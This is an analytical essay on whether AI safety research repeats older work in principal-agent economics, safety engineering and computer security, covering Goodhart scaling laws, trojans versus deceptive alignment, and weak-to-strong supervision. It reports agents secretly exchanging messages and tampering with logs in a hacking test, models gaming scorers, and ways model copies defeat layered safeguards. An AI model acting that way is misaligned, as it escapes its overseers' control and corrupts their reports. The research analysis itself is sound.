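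Suppose a new employee at the call center cares about honest explanation for its own sake, enough to supply one unit of it without a bonus. The bonus still pulls her away from explaining, but she starts from 1 instead of 0. The best bonus rate doubles to 0.8. At that rate, she supplies 0.8 of answering and 0.6 of explaining, and the surplus rises from 0.1 to 0.9. An employee who cared about both tasks exactly as the company does would produce the full surplus of 1 with no bonus.

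A developer could try something similar by training a model to value honesty and then rewarding it strongly on tasks that are easy to score. Checking that the first step worked is difficult, because a developer can't ask about earlier jobs as an employer can and has to infer the model's preferences from behavior that the same training has shaped. The o3 results show how hard it can be to tell a model that has become honest from one that has stopped writing down its calculations.

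The fourth assumption is also doubtful. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) acknowledges that AI systems will probably not receive wages, but suggests that an economic model could replace the wage with something an AI cares about, such as computing power. This works for a system that already has aims and could use computing power to pursue them. During training, though, the network cannot spend its reward, and it may or may not end up wanting high scores. The Hugging Face agents acted as if they wanted them. If a system does not, promising it a better score will not influence it, although further training still will.

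The second assumption matters most for safety. Suppose the call center's original employee discovers that she can end a call by canceling the caller's contract. Each unit of canceling raises her score by one point and costs the company 3. The company hasn't thought of this and leaves the bonus at 0.4, so she does 0.4 units of canceling. The surplus falls from 0.1 to −1.18. If the company had known about this, it would have calculated *f·μ* as 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 and paid no bonus. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, when it scored agents on a hacking test without knowing that they had found a way to exchange messages.

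Holmstrom and Milgrom make the third assumption explicitly, deriving some of their results for a world in which "court enforcement is perfect". A developer can retrain a model or switch it off without going to court, but only if it notices the misconduct and keeps control of the machines. Whether it could still do both with much more capable systems became part of a dispute about what economics can show about AI risk.

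### Whether smarter agents cause larger losses

In March 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which describes two ways AI could go badly without a sudden takeover by a single machine. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, while what they want falls behind. For example, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police reduce complaints without making anyone safer. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and game whatever standard people apply to them, until humans suddenly lose control.

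The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that these fears did not fit what economists knew about agents. He discussed agency rents, which are the extra income an agent earns because the principal and rival agents can't see everything she knows and does, and agency failure, which means that the principal gets less of what he wants. Hanson expected both losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agent's work. He wrote that the literature had found many things that make agency harder, but greater intelligence was not among them. Its models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet they still predict modest losses.

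The call center example supports Hanson's point about scaling. Suppose a more capable employee finds the same effort one-tenth as tiring. The best bonus is still 0.4, and she does ten times as much of everything. The surplus rises from 0.1 to 1 and the shortfall relative to freely directed effort rises from 0.9 to 9, but the company is better off for having hired her. If greater ability only increases output, Hanson is right that it gives the company no reason to fear her.

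But a more capable agent may also find new things to do, such as canceling contracts, and the scaling result depends on the company knowing her options. An agent in an economic model can choose only from the actions the economist wrote down, however well she reasons, although Hanson took perfectly rational agents to be "infinitely smart".

Christiano answered in the comments that the models also assume a perfectly rational principal, so they can't show what happens when only the agent reasons perfectly. He expected an agent's greater intelligence to cause the same trouble as better information, which economists agree can hurt the principal. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information, such as an agent's knowledge of her own effort, cause agency failures, and that smarter agents need not have more of that information. He added that some models combine a limited principal with a perfectly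 rational agent and don't show huge extra rents.

Very few such models seem to exist. Carlier and Davidson searched for papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and asked several contract theorists, but found only two such papers. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model this but mostly had not, because their questions concerned less rational agents. A reader pointed out that Carlier and Davidson never described how they searched, so they may have missed some. Unless there are many more, this literature is too small to support or refute Hanson's reassurance.

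Christiano also disputed this reading of his essay, telling Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually large agency rents. He expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents and grow rich collectively, leaving people with a smaller share of influence over the future even if they were wealthier than before. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Carlier and Davidson add the case of an employee who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer, where agency theory can help predict the wages but not the shooting.

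This reply removes the contradiction with economics but somewhat weakens the original essay. Hanson objected that the essay described machines that seem helpful while manipulating people, which is an agency problem and not just one of relative wealth. Carlier and Davidson concede that his reading was reasonable. If most of the harm comes from what AI systems do with their earnings, Christiano can't use the principal-agent literature as evidence for his scenario either.

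Hanson's list of factors that make agency problems harder supports his opponents more than he acknowledged. It includes hidden actions and agents that can easily coordinate. The Hugging Face agents coordinated in the hundreds, and OpenAI did not see what they were doing. His list also includes agents who are hard to replace, and in this respect AI may be easier to manage than people, because a developer can readily copy a model. Carlier and Davidson note that competition between otherwise identical agents should reduce their rents, though this is less reassuring when the copies can send each other messages.

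Hanson also asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubted that smarter advisers would leave the child worse off. Christiano answered that the child would be worse off if the neighboring king hired much smarter advisers, because keeping up would mean handing more and more decisions to advisers the child could not understand. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) looked at real child rulers. Richard III, the official protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed a ten-year-old king after 36 days.

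Armstrong's examples of murdered child rulers support his main point, that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Most economic models leave this out because they assume that a court will punish whoever breaks a contract. But the examples do not show that cleverer advisers are more dangerous. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that the useful comparison would be between child and adult rulers, because if advisers deposed both equally often, the gap in ability would seem to matter little.

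Carlier and Davidson suggest that people would soon stop using AI systems that broke their contracts, so the contracts of any systems still in use should hold. The argument assumes that people would notice in time and would still be able to stop. In the accidents that worry Bostrom, at least one of these assumptions would be false. A reader's less dramatic objection is that people might know they can't enforce the contracts but keep using the systems because the benefits exceed the losses, at least for a while.

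The same gap affects what economists can say about accidents. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a machine rewarded for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Garrett replied that if its owner thinks of one safe method but overlooks another that would kill everyone, she may end up rewarding the machine for killing everyone. He thought this was so obvious that economists had little reason to publish models of it. The lack of such models is therefore poor evidence that these accidents can't happen.

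Hanson still disagreed. He argued that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to build better models if those without unawareness failed to explain real agency problems. He also complained that critics can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the whole literature as unrealistic, but the call center's surplus fell from 0.1 to −1.18 when a single assumption failed, and AI developers have already seen that assumption fail. Carlier and Davidson object only to applying existing results directly to AI. They think new agency models could help estimate how much AI systems might earn at people's expense.

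### How much of premise 3 is left

In 2023, Phelps and Ranson applied the theory directly to language models, in an experiment summarized in a comment under Hanson's post. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the customer's interests conflicted with other aims. Agents built on both models overrode the customer's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 held more rigidly to its earlier training. One shopping task is weak evidence about later systems, but Phelps and Ranson also note that a customer who uses a finished model did not train it, and may want different things from the company that did. For that customer the model's preferences are fixed, as an employee's are in the standard theory, so the first assumption roughly holds for most users even though it fails for developers.

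*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, reinvents older economics. According to the paper, recent terms such as "covert subversion" name things already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a good result. If the definitions match, safety researchers have renamed an old idea, but that would not settle whether the old remedies work. A remedy that relies on payments or penalties still needs an agent that wants the payment and a principal who can enforce the penalty. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already recommended other economic theory that starts from the failure of such arrangements.

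Premise 3 is false as stated, because economists have studied agents that are general, know how their principals measure them, and exploit or falsify the measure. A defender can still claim that economists rarely studied agents more capable than their principals, and that their standard models do not cover agents whose preferences come from the scoring itself. Both claims fit the evidence reasonably well, though the first depends on Carlier and Davidson's search, and the second applies more to developers than to their customers.

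This smaller claim answers the reinvention charge for less AI safety work. If a paper mainly finds that systems neglect whatever their score leaves out, it repeats a result from 1991 unless it adds something, such as a measurement. A paper about a model that finds an action its developers never imagined has a better case for being new, at least relative to economics. Carlier and Davidson suggest that security, especially military security, may offer closer parallels to many AI risks than the usual economic models, since guards have sometimes killed the leaders they were supposed to protect.

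## What safety engineering and computer security already covered

Safety engineers try to stop machines and industrial plants from causing unintended harm, while computer security specialists try to stop people who intend harm. A model that games its tests doesn't fit fully into either field, because its developer did not want the behavior but the model may look for a way past each safeguard, as an attacker would. If either field had already studied such systems, premise 3 of the novelty reply would fail a second time.

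### How safety engineers look for hazards

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works backward to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) tells analysts to go back only one step at a time, because an analyst who jumps ahead can overlook a cause. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if they must all occur together to produce an event, and with an OR gate if any one of them is enough.

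Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps that draw water from the same tank, and cooling stops only if both pumps fail or the tank is empty. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, the tank is empty 1 time in 1,000, and these failures are independent. Both pumps then fail together 1 time in 10,000, and cooling stops about 1.1 times in 1,000. With one pump it would stop about 11 times in 1,000, so the second pump removes nine-tenths of the risk. A third pump would only reduce the risk to about 1 in 1,000, because the tank now causes almost all of the failures.

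These methods are decades old. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, followed a course that the regulator's staff had been taking since 1975. NASA tried such calculations earlier, at the start of the Apollo program, but abandoned them because the estimated chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA returned to them only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

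The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that analyses of this type miss many accidents because they look for something that broke. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone in, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air, although every component had done what its designers specified.

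Fault trees can represent some accidents of this kind. The NASA handbook has a category for components that work properly at the wrong time. But the analyst still has to think of the interaction before drawing it. Leveson instead proposes listing the constraints that the whole system must obey, such as that the reactor must never hold catalyst without enough cooling, and then finding out who or what enforces each one.

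In this approach, safety depends on controllers, which may be people or programs. Each controller works from a picture of what the process is doing and uses feedback to correct that picture. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, therefore measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints rather than by how often parts fail. The Hugging Face incident fits her description well, since OpenAI got no timely feedback about what its agents were doing. An engineer using her method would have asked before the test how OpenAI would find out if the agents started to exchange messages.

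Leveson also described how staff weaken safeguards without meaning any harm. Under pressure to save money and time, they find quicker ways of working, and each change seems reasonable to the person making it. Before the 1984 disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, the company had cut costs by doing without refrigeration, postponing maintenance and reducing the workforce. Leveson, following the engineer Jens Rasmussen, calls this drift an optimization process rather than a random one. Safety engineers therefore did study optimization that defeats safeguards, at least the kind that requires no understanding of the overseer. They paid less attention to cases where someone wants a safeguard to fail.

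### What an opponent does to redundancy

Even without an opponent, engineers found independence hard to achieve. In early work on reliable software, separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would fail together only once in a million. But *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that experiments showed versions often failed on the same inputs. Several versions together were still much more reliable on average than one. A review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, describes the assumption of independence as not "tenable".

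The assumption is even less reliable when there is an opponent, such as the embezzler from the earlier examples. Suppose her company checks every invoice twice, first with software and then with a clerk, and each check misses 1 fraudulent invoice in 100.

| How the two checks fail | Paid, out of 10,000 fraudulent invoices |
|---|---|
| No invoice gets past both | 0 |
| Their failures are independent | 1 |
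| Both miss exactly the same invoices | 100 |
| The embezzler knows a kind that gets past both, and submits only that kind | 10,000 |

If the failures are independent, the software misses 100 of the 10,000 invoices and the clerk misses 1 of those 100. If the clerk and the software rely on the same outdated list of suppliers, they may miss the same 100. The embezzler also gets 100 paid if she can't predict the software but has bribed the clerk, because the company then pays every invoice the software misses. For a fixed set of invoices, at most 1 in 100 gets paid, since the software alone stops the other 99.

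An embezzler who can choose which invoices to submit is not bound by that limit. Once she has found a weakness that affects only 1 ordinary fraud in 10,000, it will let all of hers through.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the calculation to AI. Ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 will all fail at once 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail together. They check seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One condition is that making an AI safe reduces its performance so much that developers are unwilling to do it. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, and that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others.

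Littlewood and Strigini had already made the general point for software, that the gain from a second version depends on how much its failures overlap with those of the first. Dung and Mai credit older engineering for the principle of layered protection. They claim only that, to their knowledge, nobody had specifically studied which AI safety techniques fail together. This narrower claim can be true even though the principle is old, and a reliability engineer could not have found their comparison of techniques in the older literature.

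When a summary of the paper appeared on a forum, a commenter objected that nuclear engineering was the wrong model. The commenter agreed that AI safety can learn from other fields, but thought only fields with "an intelligent adversarial agent" were suitable. Such an agent can make safeguards fail together even if their failures would normally be unrelated, so the commenter saw no point in studying correlations between failures. The summary's writer called this a valid criticism.

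The last row of the table supports the commenter, but the first row shows what the objection overlooks. If no invoice gets past both checks, the embezzler gains nothing by choosing among invoices. Overlap in what the safeguards miss therefore matters more when there is an opponent, although its average frequency is less informative. Littlewood and Strigini suggest making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. They doubt that designers can remove every overlap, but a designer who ignored correlations would not know which overlaps to reduce first.

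Littlewood and Strigini also argue that probability is useful against deliberate attacks. Even though an attacker knows what he is planning, the owner of the system does not know when somebody will next find a new way in. They recommend estimating the time until the first successful intrusion separately from what happens afterwards, when attackers may use the same hole heavily until the owner closes it.

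AI safety researchers are evidently not the first to repeat a neighboring field's mistakes. In their paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that security researchers were repeating misunderstandings about independence that software reliability researchers had been through years earlier. They attributed some of the two communities' disagreement to their long separation.

### Opponents on the inside

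Computer security does assume an intelligent adversary, including trusted insiders. A hospital's database administrator might sell patient records without having to break in. The usual precautions are to give staff only the access their work requires and to have two people approve anything dangerous. Companies also try to keep activity logs where the people being logged can't edit them. This advice applies directly to AI agents, since protected logs are meant to prevent the kind of tampering that investigators found among the Hugging Face agents.

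The idea that the product itself can be the threat is also old. The original trojan horses in computing were useful-looking programs that did something harmful when people ran them. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini consider both the effort an adversary has to make and supply-chain risks, such as buying a component that has already been tampered with. But in these cases a person added the harmful function deliberately. When a model learns to cheat because cheating scored well, there is no saboteur, and the developer produced the behavior without wanting it, as the designers of the English reactor did.

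Security specialists are also used to opponents more skilled than they are. Small companies have to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services, and encryption protects the messages of people who don't understand how it works. Precautions against insiders are more fragile when the insider is more capable than the people checking its work. Requiring a second person's approval would be a formality if no available reviewer understood a model's work, and adding more reviewers of the same ability would not help much.

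Running many copies of a model raises the chance that at least one gets past its safeguards. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every safeguard. A single attacker who makes ten attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. If 1,200 copies of a model make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the copies can exchange messages, as the Hugging Face agents did, they could then all use what one of them found. Security specialists know this problem from automated attacks on the internet.

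Copies of a model also undermine the rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. Two copies have the same training, so they may share a fault, like two pumps drawing from one tank. A safety engineer would notice this problem, though a security specialist who thinks only of human staff might miss it.

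The effect of training is harder to match with anything in safety engineering or computer security. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a detector catches it cheating, training may remove only the signs that the detector picks up, as may have happened with o3. By contrast, a new lock doesn't change a burglar's character, and inspecting a valve doesn't make it better at passing inspections.

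### Whether deceptive models are trojans

Stephen Casper makes a more specific claim about the overlap with security, that detecting deceptive models is "almost identical" to detecting trojans. Researchers plant trojans in neural networks to practice finding them. If Casper is right, safety researchers worried about deception can reuse most of the work on trojans.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined a deceptively aligned model as one that behaves well in training because it expects training to change its aims otherwise. In *EIS VIII* (2023), the eighth part of his sequence, Casper argued that this history matters little to an engineer debugging a finished model. She has to deal with bad behavior that has a hard-to-find trigger and probably involves a substantial amount of internal machinery, a description that also fits a trojan. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Casper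 also named trojans and deceptive alignment as examples of dangerous behavior on very unusual inputs.

The commenter Charlie Steiner replied that deception depends on the reasoning behind an act and need not produce sharply different behavior. A deceptive model might care about the impression it makes on people, helping when that makes the best impression and doing harm when harm serves it better, with no distinct switch between the two. Conversely, a model that noticed an asteroid heading for Earth would change its behavior abruptly without deceiving anyone.

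Steiner also reviewed the detection methods and found that many rely on features that deception may lack. Some look for an input that forces an image classifier to give a particular wrong label, but nobody knows what label to look for with deception. Others look for internal activity with unusual statistics, because planted behavior differs from the network's normal work, but deception is supposed to come out of the model's normal reasoning. Another method trains a classifier on many networks with trojans and many without. This takes a lot of compute for large models, and Steiner expected it to work much less well for faults that arise by themselves.

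Casper agreed with much of this and added a note to his post conceding that harmful behavior may develop gradually, which existing trojan research did not address. He had already pointed out that deception, unlike most trojans, would not arise from tampered training data. When Wenger and colleagues planted trojans more subtly in 2022, several detection methods failed, though Casper and his co-authors found that some tools could still sometimes detect such trojans. So methods that work on one type of trojan do not always work on another, and deception differs from trojans more than these types differ from each other.

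To settle this, researchers would need models that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception, and an independent way to tell when they were deceiving. They could then compare how well detectors developed on trojans work on these models and on planted examples. The test should include models that mislead people gradually. It should also include honest models that change course for good reasons, to measure false alarms. If the detectors did about as well as on planted examples, Casper would be right for practical purposes, despite any philosophical differences.

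The published experiments mostly use planted behavior. Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Anthropic then turned to probes of the models' internal activity, on the theory that it may be hard for a model to deceive people without "thinking" about deception. This work supports Casper's view that planted examples are useful for practice, but it can't show that probes would work on deception that nobody planted. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes the relationship more cautiously, as an analogy.

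Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) comes closer to the right experiment. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know about it to investigate. An objective can affect ordinary behavior without a trigger, so this design addresses part of Steiner's objection. But the researchers still chose and planted the objective, so even if every team found it immediately, Steiner could say that planted objectives are easier to find.

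The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence about misconduct that nobody planted. Investigators learned what the agents were doing by reading their messages, not by finding a trigger, which favors Steiner's position. But it is only one incident, and it did not test a trojan detector.

On this evidence, "almost identical" is too strong. Safety researchers working on abrupt failures with a definite trigger should start from research on trojans, but gradual deception requires better tools. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, warns against deploying an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection. It also considers using lie detectors to help train models and concludes that they are not yet robust enough.

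### Whether a new combination is enough

Most of the features that defenders might call new have precedents individually. Security specialists have dealt with hostile products, highly skilled opponents and attacks by many copies of a program. Safety engineers have dealt with harmful behavior that makers caused unintentionally. Neither field, in its usual form, had to deal with a product that learns to behave like an intelligent adversary from the training meant to improve it. The combination is therefore new, and the effect of training is its least familiar part.

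A new combination of features supports a claim of novelty only if the features interact in a way that makes an older result fail. Using copies of one model as the two approvers does undermine the two-approver rule, because the copies can fail for the same reason, but safety engineers already knew about shared causes of failure. A paper that reports this weakness as a discovery is open to the charge of reinvention, even if the system it studies did not exist ten years ago.

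Training a model against its own detector better supports the claim that AI safety research raises problems new to safety engineering and computer security, because the developer can end up with a model that passes the inspection only because the inspection shaped it.

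## When restating an old problem for deep learning adds something

Restating an old problem in the terms of deep learning is not always a contribution, so it can't always answer the charge of reinvention. Replacing "employee" with "neural network" throughout an economics paper, for example, would teach nobody anything.

### Why reformulations sometimes pay

A reader of Casper's posts on interpretability defended reframing with a general argument. Nobody sees all the consequences of what they know, so stating familiar facts in a new way can help people see some they had missed.

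The usual example comes from physics. To predict a pendulum's swing with Newton's laws, a student normally works out the forces on it, including the changing pull of the rod. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange found a way to describe the pendulum by a single angle and derive its motion from its energy, without calculating the rod's pull. Both methods predict the same swing, but physicists later built much of quantum theory on Lagrange's formulation and a related one by William Rowan Hamilton, rather than on Newton's.

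These benefits can take a long time to appear. Modern physicists make great use of the principle of least action, which determines which of its possible paths a system will take. Lagrange knew an early version and thought it a simple consequence of mechanics with no special importance. In 1834, 21 years after Lagrange died, Hamilton introduced the version physicists use now. A critic who dismisses a restatement in its first year may therefore be wrong.

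Casper replied that reframing is sometimes productive, but that a few good examples don't make it good in general. The argument didn't make him glad that safety researchers were doing redundant work in isolation. Casper's position is the stronger one. Historians of physics remember the reformulations that succeeded, and nobody has counted the ones that led nowhere. Lagrange also knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly, so his success doesn't show that it helps to restate work one hasn't read.

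Even when restating an old problem for deep learning adds something, the paper should still cite the older work. Besides crediting the original author, a citation helps readers who know the older version decide whether they need the new one, and lets other readers look up what the older field found out next.

### A test for restatements

A reasonable test is whether a restatement yields a prediction, measurement, method or counterexample that the original did not. Suppose someone turns the proverb about foxes guarding henhouses into the rule that an AI model should not grade copies of itself. The rule alone fails this test, but it would pass if its author predicted that models give their copies' answers higher marks than equally good answers from other models, measured the difference, or found a grading method that removed it. An experiment in which models marked their copies' answers more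 harshly would also pass, as a counterexample to the proverb.

Judging whether a restatement adds something requires comparing it with everything the older field had published, not just its best-known slogan. Otherwise, almost any paper with an equation would seem to add something.

Textbooks fail this test, although scientists rightly value them. But textbook writers claim only to explain, whereas the restatement reply is used to defend work presented as research. A restatement that fails the test now may also pass it later, as the history of the action principle shows. Passing proves little, since a paper can add one unimportant number to an old idea, or add something important without crediting the earlier work.

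### Measuring Goodhart's law

The social scientist Donald Campbell published many of the ideas behind Goodhart's law in 1969, and the economist Charles Goodhart published his own version in 1975. A developer can't use the law to calculate how far a chatbot can be trained against a reward model before it gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure this. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. A language model generated pairs of answers, and they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized language models against a proxy and used the gold model to check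 whether the answers had really improved.

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model itself. To measure how far each method moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the model gives every answer as often as before, and it grows as the model gives previously rare answers more often. They defined the distance *d* as the square root of this divergence.

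With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. These formulas fitted the gold score *R*, measured from the starting model's average:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The coefficient *α* describes the initial gain and *β* the loss that eventually overtakes it. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, it peaks at *d* = 5 with a gold score of 2.5. At *d* = 10 the score is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the starting model's.

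For the reinforcement learning curve, I use *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. The gold score then peaks at about 1.36 when *d* is about 2.7 and returns to zero when *d* is about 7.4. Whatever the coefficients, the curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so it falls more gradually than the first curve. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't be right for very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

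Sampling many answers moves a model surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence for best-of-*n* sampling as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The distance *d* is the square root of this, so it is about 2.4 when choosing among 1,000 answers and only about 3.2 when choosing among 60,000. To reach the peak at *d* = 5 in the invented example, a developer would have to generate about 200 billion answers to each question. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model nearly always writes the same answer, choosing among a thousand of them changes almost nothing. The correction should matter little for long answers, which rarely repeat.

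This restatement passes the test as a measurement and as a prediction. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results when they extended the experiment to up to 60,000. They also found regularities that nobody could have derived from the law. For instance, larger proxies had smaller values of *β*, so developers could optimize against them for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

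The experiment also showed that regression to the mean, which statisticians have understood for more than a century, can't fully explain Goodhart's law. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two vary equally, half of each extra point on the proxy is real improvement. Under these assumptions, true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, whereas the gold score in the experiment did fall.

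Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline came from proxies scoring answers unlike any in their training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra words have stopped helping.

The idea of a rise followed by a fall was not new. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that found very similar curves in toy environments. Economists also had models of distorted measures, though in the simplest of these the value of the work keeps rising. Gao and colleagues added measurements of the curve for language models and showed that these could be used to predict results nobody had seen yet.

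Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model, which stands in for a person, may share some of the proxies' mistakes because it resembles them. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what people reward and what they want. The language models were too weak to manipulate their scorers deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may fail for models that can. Agents in the Hugging Face incident investigated how their scorer worked, so extending the 2022 curves to such systems would require new measurements.

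### Later evidence on the curves

Other researchers soon tried the formulas on methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula was a good fit for how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. But a quadratic curve in *d*, which is the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirmed the rise and fall but not which formula was right.

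*RePO* (2025) replaced the KL divergence in the reinforcement learning formula with a different measure of training progress and still got a good fit. The pattern may be very general, or a formula with two adjustable coefficients may be able to fit almost any curve that rises and then falls. Predicting results in advance, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-*n* sampling, is a harder test than fitting a curve afterwards.

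Developers often try to prevent the decline by penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed mathematically that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not, so a random crowd may include a billionaire but nobody ten meters tall. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was at the start. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is a warning about future sources of reward rather than about those models.

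This theorem restates Goodhart's law, and it passes the test because it provides a counterexample. A developer who knew only the law might reasonably have hoped that a penalty on distance would always be enough.

In the 2022 experiment, results for different amounts of preference data followed no clean rule. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. If *K* is the limit on the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the smaller of √*K* and √(log *M*).

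The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. When data is the limiting factor, the idealized formula requires 100 million comparisons to double the gain achieved with 100. It also implies that a developer with ten times as much data should raise the limit on divergence by only about 2.3. Setting the limit lower than the data justifies gives up possible improvements, while setting it higher may lead the model to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

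Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and plain log *M* explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. Plain log *M* did slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. A linear formula fitted badly in every case, so the main practical conclusion doesn't depend on which of the two logarithmic formulas is right.

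The theory explains why the gold score rises and why the rise has to stop, but it doesn't derive the decline. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root of *K* to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of selection bias in statistics. So the rising half of the curve had a precedent outside AI safety, and a researcher who knew that work could have guessed the shape of that half.

### Weak supervisors and noisy labels

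Machine learning researchers have studied for years how to train a system on labels that are partly wrong. Safety researchers have restated this as a related problem, how people could supervise an AI system that is much better at a task than they are. For example, a reviewer might have to approve a million lines of code that no human could follow.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could have done with a perfect supervisor.

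They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the large model would get 80% with correct labels. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the supervisor, it has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, for a score of 75%. A score of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor. The score becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor gets 78% instead of 60%, one percentage point of accuracy is half the gap.

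Researchers who study noisy labels would not be surprised that a student model can outperform the teacher that labeled its training data. Imagine a teacher that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets a fifth of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, most labels on any group of similar reviews are still correct, and a student that learns the general pattern will make fewer mistakes than the teacher. But if the teacher misreads sarcasm, nearly all the sarcastic reviews have the wrong label, and the student learns to misread sarcasm too.

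A weak supervisor's mistakes are mostly of the second kind, which is much harder to correct. Burns and colleagues explain this and cite the earlier research on it. They describe their problem as a special type of learning from unreliable labels that differs from most earlier work because the student is far more capable than the teacher. It is therefore unfair to accuse them of hiding the older problem under a new name.

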